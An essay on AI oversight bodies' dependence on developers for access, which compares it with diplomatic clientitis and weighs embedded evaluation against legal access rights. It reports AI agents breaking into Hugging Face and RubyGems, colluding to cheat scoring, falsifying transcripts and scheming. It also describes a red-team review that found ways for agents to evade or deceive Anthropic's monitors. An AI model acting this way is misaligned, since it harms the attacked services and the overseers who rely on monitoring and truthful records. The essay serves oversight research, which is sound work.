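# How AI oversight bodies can keep independent sources while depending on developers for access: lessons from clientitis in diplomacy

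## Oversight bodies, the access they are given, and what clientitis means

Clientitis, or localitis, is the tendency of diplomats, or anyone else posted to observe a host, to see and report events as the host does. American diplomats and their critics have used the word for decades, nearly always as a reproach. The tendency arises because observers commonly depend on their hosts for access. An embassy learns much of what it knows because the host government admits its staff and talks to them, and the government can stop doing either at any time.

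People who oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position. The companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, hold the unreleased models and internal records, and employ the people who understand both. Outsiders who want to examine these companies need access, which means permission to use models and systems, see records or speak to staff that the public cannot reach. Public oversight bodies, which test or regulate developers, need this access. So do evaluators, the mostly private organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices from outside. The developer usually decides who gets access, which gives it some influence over the people whose job is to report on it.

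### Three public bodies and what they can see

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test models before and after release for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and test the safeguards meant to block misuse. Developers provide the models by agreement. No British statute requires them to, and the institute has no general right to read their internal records.

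The American body also began with a voluntary arrangement. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, the political philosopher Reich (2025) recalled that the Biden administration obtained promises of pre-release access from developers in 2023, then set up a US AI Safety Institute to run the tests. Reich worked there from April 2024 to January 2025. Congress never authorised or separately funded the institute, so the Commerce Department paid for a very small staff out of what Reich called "couch change". Reich had no direct view of the negotiations with the companies but doubted that they were difficult, since the promises suited both sides. The companies could say that an outsider was checking their models, and the tests might protect them from liability if a model contributed to a disaster. Such outside testing also worried Reich, because people might take a few narrow tests as certification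 that a model was safe.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 had renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its work still depends on developers' consent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with it in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in 2024, and those agreements continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can measure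 what a model is able to do even where the public version would refuse.

CAISI's position has since become less secure. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the centre has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed news of a plan to transfer three of the centre's senior officials there.

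A June 2026 executive order gave the US government a second route to the models, through the National Security Agency. The agency's director uses classified criteria to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before anyone else, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. Commentators disagree about whether this still amounts to consent. The legal forum Just Security pointed out that the order creates no compulsory licence, and argued that courts would quickly stop one without a statute behind it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* holds that the framework is voluntary in name only. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the administration has refused to give key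 documents about the framework to a non-profit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In extreme cases it can recall a model, as a Commission spokesman reminded developers in September (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright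 (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The developers the Office has questioned include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews reporting, adds that the Office acted because it considered the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Office is also small for the task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

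### Why private evaluators matter

One public body now says little publicly and another has very few staff, so much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from private evaluators. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents (models that act on their own over many steps) can complete. Apollo Research, which began in London, tests whether models deceive the people who supervise them. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in the technical document for its model Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early version, found it prone to scheming, and advised against releasing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour the following month.

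Governments rely on private organisations too. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale AI built it with CAISI, on a subject the government chose, and keeps the questions secret so that models cannot learn them in advance. Scale ran about 30 models and found that they mostly answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. This work is useful, but Meta, itself a developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and CAISI has to keep that in mind when it uses the results. The private role is about to grow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed with the White House to hire their own outside safety auditors by 31 December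 2026.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding standard for independence. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers, data and models. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. Among the twelve African evaluation projects it covers, those that controlled the design of their tests but not the resources needed to run them were never more than partly independent. The sample is small, and the coding rests on published documents, so it may miss informal arrangements. METR and Apollo have far more resources than most of those projects, but they too design their own tests and run them on models that belong to someone else. Some evaluators' staff now work inside developers,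 under contracts that the developer can decline to renew.

### Three mechanisms under one word

The "client" in clientitis is a client in the lawyer's sense, someone whose interests one represents. Clientitis may date from the nineteenth century, when long-term expatriates with weak ties to home staffed many small missions. By the Nixon years, the State Department was moving officers between regions to guard against it. Robert D. Kaplan, in *The Arabists*, thought the problem was especially common among American diplomats in the Middle East because Arabic takes years to learn and is useful in many capitals, so an officer could spend a whole career in the region.

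The word has also long been used as a political accusation. The Heritage Foundation's *The State Department's Structure Puts It at Odds With the White House* (1988) used it to argue for closer presidential control of career diplomats. Anthony Lake, who had resigned from the Foreign Service and later became national security adviser, acknowledged in *Somoza Falling* that the danger was real, but warned that reflexive accusations could discourage officers from reporting accurately. An accusation of clientitis is therefore weak evidence that the problem exists. The term also covers at least three mechanisms, which can occur separately and need different remedies.

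One is selection, where the host chooses what the visitor sees. In 1933, during the famine in Ukraine, Soviet officials took Édouard Herriot, a former French prime minister, on a carefully prepared tour there, and he came home denying that there was a famine. A tour like this can mislead an honest visitor without lobbying or bribery, because even reasonable conclusions will be wrong if they are drawn from a skewed sample. Documents that a developer volunteers are also this kind of sample, even if each one is accurate.

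Another is self-censorship, where the visitor softens a report for fear of losing access. In July 2019 a newspaper printed leaked cables in which Kim Darroch, the British ambassador in Washington, had called the Trump administration inept. The president announced that he would no longer deal with Darroch, who resigned within days, and other diplomats feared that reporting would become less candid. Darroch had not softened his reports, but what happened to him might lead the next envoy to do so. Adan and colleagues, drawing on work by Meredith Whittaker, describe the same pressure on researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure. These researchers have a reason to avoid findings that could endanger future access, even if nobody censors them. Bribery involves a corrupt bargain for private gain, but a visitor can self-censor without any bargain, to protect their ability to do the job.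 Unlike lobbying, self-censorship can benefit a host who says nothing. The visitor still knows the truth, however, and might report it through a safer channel.

A visitor can also adopt the host's outlook. The Heritage Foundation's account is mostly about this. Years of immersion in a country's language and customs make an officer sensitive to its concerns, while nothing in the work renews the officer's knowledge of home. Career incentives add to the effect, since superiors reward expertise on foreign countries and may mark down an officer who takes a tough line without orders. Such an officer may sincerely make the host's case without having been bought, even while resisting the host's lobbyists.

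This third mechanism is the hardest to prove, as the Heritage Foundation's own example shows. Congress had voted to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's observer office at the United Nations, and the State Department fought the closure, partly because most foreign countries opposed it. The Heritage Foundation saw this as clientitis. But in June 1988, months before the paper appeared, a federal judge had ruled that the new statute did not override America's treaty obligations to the UN, and the office stayed open. The diplomats may have sympathised with foreigners or simply given sound advice. A favourable report on a developer raises the same difficulty, because a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether the evaluator has become too lenient or the developer has behaved well.

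### The diplomat's dilemma in treaty form

Nearly every state has joined the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which sets the terms on which embassies operate. Its rules are roughly similar to the conditions an evaluator works under when its access depends on a developer's consent.

| Point | Embassy, under the Convention | Evaluator with access by consent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The host must agree to a new ambassador beforehand and need not explain a refusal (Article 4) | The developer picks its evaluators and need not explain a refusal |
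| Removal | The host may declare any diplomat unwelcome at any time, without giving reasons (Article 9) | The developer may end the arrangement as the contract allows, or not offer another |
| Task | To learn about conditions in the country "by all lawful means" and report home (Article 3) | To find out what models can do, or how the developer manages them, and report |
| Limits | Diplomats must obey local law, stay out of internal affairs and conduct official business through the foreign ministry or another agreed ministry (Article 41) | The contract sets the scope of the work, the staff contacts and the duties of confidentiality |
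| Protection | The host may not open official correspondence or arrest a diplomat (Articles 27 and 29) | No immunity; the developer may have a right to review the report before publication |

The rules conflict when an embassy wants to meet people whom the host dislikes. Suppose a political officer arranges to see the leaders of a banned party. Article 3 makes finding out what they think part of the officer's job, as long as the means are lawful. Article 41 makes the meeting a breach if it amounts to interference, which the Convention does not define. In practice no court has to decide which applies, because Article 9 lets the host send the officer home without giving a reason. The officer has to guess how much the host will tolerate, and the cautious choice is to stay away. An evaluator deciding whether to take a call from a developer's unhappy employee has to make much the same guess about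 the developer.

The diplomat is better off in the last row of the table. A host country can expel a diplomat for writing a hostile dispatch, but it is not allowed to read the dispatch or jail the diplomat. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe AI models without permission risk legal threats as well as the loss of access.

### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that a developer is subject to law and a foreign state, for most purposes, is not. No court can order a government to open its ministries to an embassy, but a legislature can require a company to answer questions or admit inspectors, and can forbid it to punish employees who talk to them. Nor can a developer expel the EU AI Office, as a host government can expel diplomats. Embassies will always depend on their hosts' goodwill, but the British and American institutes depend on developers' goodwill because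 their legislatures have so far chosen not to pass such laws.

Article 3 lists promoting friendly relations among an embassy's functions, alongside reporting, so some of what critics call clientitis is an envoy doing what the treaty provides for. An evaluator has no such duty, so it has less excuse for warmth toward developers. CAISI falls somewhere in between. The commerce secretary has made it industry's main point of contact in the US government, and NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the aims of its agreements. Its officials therefore have reasons besides access to stay on good terms with developers.

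Expulsion also works differently for evaluators. Governments hesitate to expel diplomats because the other side can expel theirs in return, whereas a developer that drops an evaluator puts none of its own staff at risk. It does lose the credibility that, on Reich's account, made outside testing attractive, but how much this harms the developer depends on whether anyone hears of it.

AI evaluation may also differ from the diplomatic case, in which an envoy is assumed to arrive with a different outlook and slowly lose it. Reich remarked that many AI safety organisations cluster in the East Bay, near San Francisco, and have ties to the same funders and intellectual communities. If evaluators and developers' staff come from the same small community, an evaluator may share much of the developer's outlook from the first day, and a shorter posting would do little to change that.

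Finally, the term clientitis implies that diplomats may become biased at their posts and that officials in the capital can correct them. The Heritage Foundation therefore proposed giving the president's appointees more control over diplomats. But in CAISI's case, some critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could themselves lead officials to alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others expected those ties to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

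## The case for working closely with developers

An overseer that depends on developers for access risks clientitis, but many people who work on AI oversight think that keeping a distance would be worse. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for working closely with developers. It proposes that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices, with about as much access to systems, staff and documents as an employee doing similar work.

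The argument starts with the dangers that arise inside the companies. Developers use their most capable models in their own research and operations, often before anyone outside can use them. Whether this is safe depends on the models' tasks and permissions and on how well they are monitored. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened during internal tests, and Charnock and colleagues cite a news report of a similar case at Meta.

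Outsiders cannot see most of this. They usually test a model over the internet, without access to the systems the developer runs it in. A developer could build them a replica of those systems, but they would struggle to confirm that it matched the original, which changes all the time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that published information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Apollo Research (2026) adds that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Apollo wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which covers a model's internal workings as well as its answers.

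The last step in the argument is that overseers learn more through trust than through formal demands. Developers' staff know their own systems best, as the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, stresses. An outsider needs their help even to know what to ask for. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, UK AISI wrote that it needed to work with companies to settle how much information each side should share. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators on site can follow up surprises quickly and notice when a document leaves something out. They also expect employees to tell these evaluators things in conversation that they would not put through formal channels, including worries they have not raised with management. The paper lists this among the risks to developers, but for an overseer it may be the best reason to work on site.

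Closeness also has advantages for the developer. It can show evaluators more when they use its laptops in its offices than when it has to send secrets over the internet. Apollo Research argues that a trusted outsider can inspect sensitive material and publish only the conclusion, which makes the developer's claims more credible. Evaluators may find a flaw before it causes an incident, and if an incident happens, they already know the systems and have a contract in place. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised employee-like access.

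Advocates of working closely with developers also propose safeguards against dependence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, in either direction. They also want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Charnock and colleagues would have evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, with developers allowed to remove only sensitive information. But to reassure nervous developers, they also mention a clause that would let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything. Evaluators working under that clause would have a strong reason to avoid unwelcome findings, because those findings might never be published.

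### Three weeks at Anthropic

Developers had begun to share internal documents and models with METR before anyone worked on site. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of its assessment of whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, and METR published a critique, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

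In the first embedded assessment, in March 2026, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its own AI agents, to find their weaknesses. Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and made staff available for questions, according to METR (2026). His 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some of his METR colleagues saw a redacted version. METR published a longer account of the findings in May.

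Rein found several new vulnerabilities, including ways for an agent to avoid monitoring or deceive the monitors. Anthropic fixed one within a day. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but thought the chance of catching any particular attack was much lower. METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's latest risk report.

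Rein was most reassured by how poor the models were as attackers. He gave them 32 ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls, half good and half bad, and asked which were which. The best model got 59% right, when guessing would get 50%. A human researcher got about 90% on a sample of 12. Rein wrote that much of his confidence in the monitoring depended on the models lacking information about how it worked, and that he would expect misaligned models trained on the relevant code to get away with serious attacks. This shows the value of working closely with a developer, because an outsider testing the public model could not have learned how weak the monitoring was or why it was still probably adequate.

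The review was small, however. One person examined part of one company's defences, and because the full report is private, readers have to rely on METR's judgement of how serious the flaws were. In October 2026 METR announced that, in a further review, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

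### Six days at OpenAI

The second on-site review followed the attack on Hugging Face. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Many had tasks that faults in the test had made impossible, and they looked together for ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked and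 were less interested in stealing answers. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the team checked, which matters to anyone who relies on such records to supervise AI.

The way the investigation grew is good evidence that a cooperative relationship is valuable. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. When the investigators raised questions about how it had assembled the data, it invited them back. When they complained that the data were incomplete, it invited them a third time and gave them a more comprehensive set. On the third visit, they discovered that a word that appeared throughout the agents' messages was an agent's name and not, as they had thought, a phase of a project.

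But OpenAI also set the investigation's limits. It chose the dates to cover and excluded its own response to the incident and a later attack by agents on its infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or inspect infrastructure data directly. The investigators had so much text to read in so little time that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Afterwards METR asked for deeper access in future investigations, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

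OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of the terms. It allowed 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

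METR wrote in a footnote to its report that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". It said its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. This is close to the self-censorship that diplomats worry about, though diplomats seldom admit to it in the dispatch itself. The admission helps readers judge the report, but they still cannot tell which sentences were affected.

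Both reviews produced findings that embarrassed the host company, so neither was a whitewash. They are strong evidence that evaluators need inside access, but weaker evidence that evaluators need to be on friendly terms with developers. Both companies had chosen to cooperate, and nobody has yet compared the results with those of an inspection that a developer could not refuse.

### Why send a sympathetic envoy?

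Diplomatic theory offers a separate argument for friendliness. "Diplomacy Through Agents", a chapter in Lindsey's *Essays on Information and Conflict* (2016), uses a formal model to show why a government might deliberately choose an ambassador who leans towards the host.

Suppose a host adopts a policy that affects the sending government by an amount x, which is negative if the policy does harm. The sender can force the host to change course, for instance with sanctions, but doing so leaves the sender worse off by c, so it will act only if x is below −c. The sender and its envoy know x, but the host does not. The host has little reason to believe a threat from the sender, because a government that didn't intend to act would make the same threat.

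The envoy values the policy at x + b, where b measures the envoy's sympathy for the host. The host knows b. An envoy with no sympathy objects to every harmful policy, including many that the sender would tolerate. A sympathetic envoy objects only when the harm is greater than b, so the host can infer from an objection that the matter is serious. Let p be the probability that the sender will act, given an objection. The host gives way if the policy is worth less to it than its loss from a conflict multiplied by p/(1 − p). Greater sympathy raises p, which makes the host more likely to give way.

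The disadvantage for the sender is that the envoy never makes some objections. If b is as large as c, the host believes every objection, but the sender wins no concessions on matters it would not have fought over. Lindsey proved that the best envoy always has b above zero and below c.

He also worked through an example in which c is 1 and the sender would act against half of the host's policies. With an unsympathetic envoy, 59% of objections have real intent behind them, and the host gives way over only about 1% of policies. When b is about 0.5, 72% of objections have real intent behind them, the host gives way over 69% of policies, and conflict almost disappears. When b reaches 1, all objections have real intent behind them, but the host gives way over only 50% of policies because the envoy keeps quiet about the rest.

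Lindsey's main historical case is Walter Hines Page, the American ambassador in London from 1913 to 1918 and an open admirer of Britain. In July 1915 the British cabinet decided to treat cotton as contraband, which threatened a major American export. The US secretary of state warned the British ambassador in Washington, with no apparent effect. Page then gave the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, the same warning, and within hours the cabinet was debating whether to back down. Britain eventually banned the trade, but it spent an estimated £20 million on American cotton to keep the price up.

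Lindsey counts eight such disputes. Britain made concessions in all five where Page supported his own government and held firm in the three where he sided with Britain. This fits the model, but Lindsey admits that the evidence on cotton is indirect, because the cabinet did not yet keep formal minutes in 1915. A reviewer of his later book in the Foreign Service Journal (2023) found none of its case studies particularly convincing as support for such broad conclusions.

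This model explains why a host believes a friendly envoy, but not why it would confide in one. *Delegated Diplomacy* (Lindsey, 2023) also addresses the second question. Spokojny (2023), a former American diplomat, describes the book's "elicitation game", in which a sympathetic envoy draws more information out of the host and so makes cooperation more likely. A host that reveals a secret risks the other government using it against them. The risk is smaller if the envoy cares about the host's interests and will be discreet. British officials confided in Page for this reason.

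Discretion has a drawback, because the envoy may also keep secrets from their own government. Spokojny recounts another of Lindsey's examples, David Ormsby-Gore, the British ambassador in Washington during the Cuban Missile Crisis. President Kennedy trusted him like a member of his own cabinet, and Ormsby-Gore regularly withheld vital information from London to help the Americans.

### What happens when an ambassador leaves

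*Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy* (Malis 2021) offers statistical evidence that ambassadors matter. Its theory is a bargaining argument but, unlike Lindsey's, has no formal model. An ambassador wants good relations with the host government more than other officials at home do, and has enough influence at home to protect them. The host can therefore settle a quarrel quietly, trusting the ambassador to deliver what the two sides agree. When the ambassador leaves, both sides know that the temporary replacement has less influence at home. Promises become less credible, so the host has more reason to press its demands by other means.

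In 1994, for example, the American ambassador to Canada, James Blanchard, calmed a dispute over salmon by persuading the White House to limit the American catch. He left in the spring of 1996, and the post was still vacant a year later when Canada began seizing American fishing boats.

Governments sometimes withdraw ambassadors when they expect trouble, so comparing years with and without an ambassador would not prove much. Malis avoided this problem by using the State Department's practice of rotating ambassadors about every three years. An ambassador who arrived three years ago is likely to leave now whatever the state of relations, so he used past arrivals to isolate the routine departures. His data cover American ambassadors worldwide from 1960 to 2014, though the figures on disputes stop in 2010.

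A change of ambassador raised the probability of a militarised dispute that year by 2.2 percentage points and cut American exports to the country by about 10%. The first effect is large, since such disputes occurred in only about 1% of years without a change, but the estimate is imprecise and only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. As a check, Malis looked for the same effects a year before and a year after the expected departure and did not find them. "Militarised dispute" is a broad term that covers the seizure of fishing boats as well as much more serious threats and uses of force.

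### Does this apply to a body that judges its host?

Lindsey's own work suggests that much of this case does not carry over to AI evaluators. When he changed his model so that the party needing the information chooses the agent, the result reversed, and the best agent was strongly biased towards that party. An adviser does not need the other side to believe them, so sympathy with that side brings no benefit. Lindsey concluded that governments should keep diplomacy separate from intelligence and advice. An evaluator's main job is to find out what a developer is doing and tell others, which is much closer to an intelligence officer's job than an ambassador's. Spokojny likewise thinks that reporting may call for an agent fully aligned with the home government.

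British officials trusted Page because he was pro-British, and officials in Washington discounted his reports for the same reason. Grey later wrote that Page had helped Britain judge when to be careful and when it "could safely be firm". An evaluator who gave a developer similar guidance would be telling it which safety failures it could get away with.

Malis measured disputes and trade, not whether ambassadors reported accurately. Fewer disputes are good for two countries that want to avoid conflict, but between an overseer and a developer they could mean either that the developer is behaving well or that the overseer has stopped objecting. His findings still suggest that an experienced person with standing at home is hard to replace quickly, which supports the claim that evaluators already on site will respond faster to an incident.

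Lindsey's model carries over best to getting flaws fixed, where an evaluator does have to convince the developer. Engineers may take a warning more seriously from someone who does not complain about everything. By the same logic, a friendly evaluator's published criticism is strong evidence of a problem, while its approval is weak evidence that all is well, because a sympathetic observer lets smaller problems pass. If METR leans towards developers at all, the vulnerabilities it found at Anthropic deserve more weight than its assurance that they did not undermine the company's main claims.

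The elicitation game applies to AI oversight only if the evaluator can pass on what it hears. A developer may tell a trusted evaluator a great deal in confidence, and the oversight body then learns little from the relationship. Lindsey's remedy would be for one person to maintain the relationship and another to write the verdict. At OpenAI, the same three people questioned the staff, negotiated the redactions and wrote the report.

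## The case for access as a legal right

METR got inside access to Anthropic and OpenAI because both companies invited it. People who want access to be a legal right object to its depending on an invitation, however honest the inspectors are. A developer can stop inviting an evaluator after a harsh report, or invite only those it expects to get along with. Editorial control and conflict-of-interest rules don't prevent either. If the law obliged the developer to let an overseer in, the overseer could return even after publishing a damning report.

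The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, makes this case in *Safety first?* (2024) by comparing AI with medicines. Drug companies help regulators decide how to run trials, but the regulator has the final say on whether a drug goes on sale. The UK's AI Safety Institute could neither demand access to a model nor stop its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to grant both powers, and to extend the right of access to training data and documentation. That right makes the overseer less dependent on the developer, and the power to stop a release gives its findings consequences.

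### How voluntary access has worked

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, developers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In April 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". Six months after the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, relying on press reports, wrote that three of the four major developers had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute the pre-release access it asked for.

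Some of the difficulty was practical. Haven (2024) explained in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* that developers had to find a secure way to share unreleased models with several governments and fit the tests into tight release schedules. But the access the institute did get was also limited. It could usually only send prompts to a model and read the replies, and it had no assurance that the version it tested was the one the public would use.

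The UK's position then improved without legislation. Haven found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had kept their promise by June 2024, though it was unclear whether OpenAI had shared anything before release. Hersey (2024) reported in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that one of those 16 models was OpenAI's. By August 2026 the institute was receiving unreleased models from all three companies, according to the law firm TLT (2026). Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the summit as prime minister, concluded that the voluntary system worked and said that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate" (Olson, 2025, *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*).

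The European Union had more trouble getting access in 2026. Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at hacking, only to selected companies and the UK institute. The European Commission met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access, while OpenAI offered the Commission a cybersecurity model unprompted, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got a later model, Mythos 5, in September, three months after Anthropic's chosen partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

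Anthropic may have had good reasons to treat the two differently. The UK institute had more experience of testing such models, and a Commission spokesman could not say how the EU would keep one secure. But the decision was Anthropic's, and developers also decide how much access other evaluators get. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) observes that evaluators without existing relationships with developers often cannot get full access to models and training data.

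The 2024 dispute therefore suggests that an overseer cannot count on access at any particular moment. It is weak evidence that developers will refuse to cooperate, since most of them eventually cooperated. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes an earlier British government plan to make the companies' promises legally binding, but the plan has not become law. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute called again in July 2026 for a regulator able to compel access. By then the Ada Lovelace Institute was praising the UK institute's technical ability but criticising its lack of any connection to enforcement.

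### What the EU can compel

The EU AI Act comes closest to what the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that escalate:

- **Article 91** lets the AI Office demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other records.
- **Article 92** lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. The Office can use this power when the documents are insufficient, or when the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk.
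- **Article 93** lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

All three are now in force, and the Commission can fine a developer for refusing either information or access. By early December it had publicly used only its power to request information, and had used it mildly. The August letters were what the Act calls simple requests. Euractiv explained that if a developer ignores one, the Commission can send another, and a fine can follow if the developer ignores that too. The letters asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. Such questions let a regulator with legal powers check the terms that developers set for private evaluators, who cannot easily complain about them.

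The Office still prefers informal dialogue to formal requests. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool, with formal powers reserved for when these are not enough. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that some developers had received no request in August because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice can also expect more trust and fewer requests than those that refuse, such as Meta. This makes sensible use of a small staff, provided the dialogue produces the same information. But it also means that a developer on good terms with the regulator faces fewer formal questions, so developers still benefit from a warm relationship even when the regulator has legal powers.

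A more serious uncertainty is whether the powers cover unreleased models, since the break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests. The Commission says that a developer's duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Lawyers quoted in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) think the Act's research exemption places testing outside these powers. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori explains that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market, and an agent can escape from a laboratory long before then. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the powers are sufficient and that the Office mainly lacks staff, expertise and political backing.

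Even with a right to demand records, an overseer still needs to learn that an incident has happened, and the Act has already run into this more basic problem. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the incident report the Act required.

### American state laws

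American states have mostly required developers to disclose information. Of the four laws below, only the one in Illinois makes a developer submit to an outside examination.

| Law | What developers must do | Outside examination | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | None required | In force since January 2026 |
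| New York RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | None required, though a new state office will oversee developers | From January 2027 |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | The state approves independent verifiers, which developers may choose to use | Approval scheme due by 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo annual audits of catastrophic risk | Mandatory, by competent and financially independent auditors | Audits from 2028 |

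SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to the largest developers and carry fines, which gives these companies a reason to be truthful. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. But the developer writes the framework, assesses the risks and prepares the summary. Although the developer can be fined for lying, an official who reads these documents is like a diplomat who relies on the host government's press releases.

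*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the newer laws on outside verification. SB 813 lets an organisation earn official approval by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Approval could help an unknown evaluator prove that it is competent, but it does not give that evaluator access to a developer.

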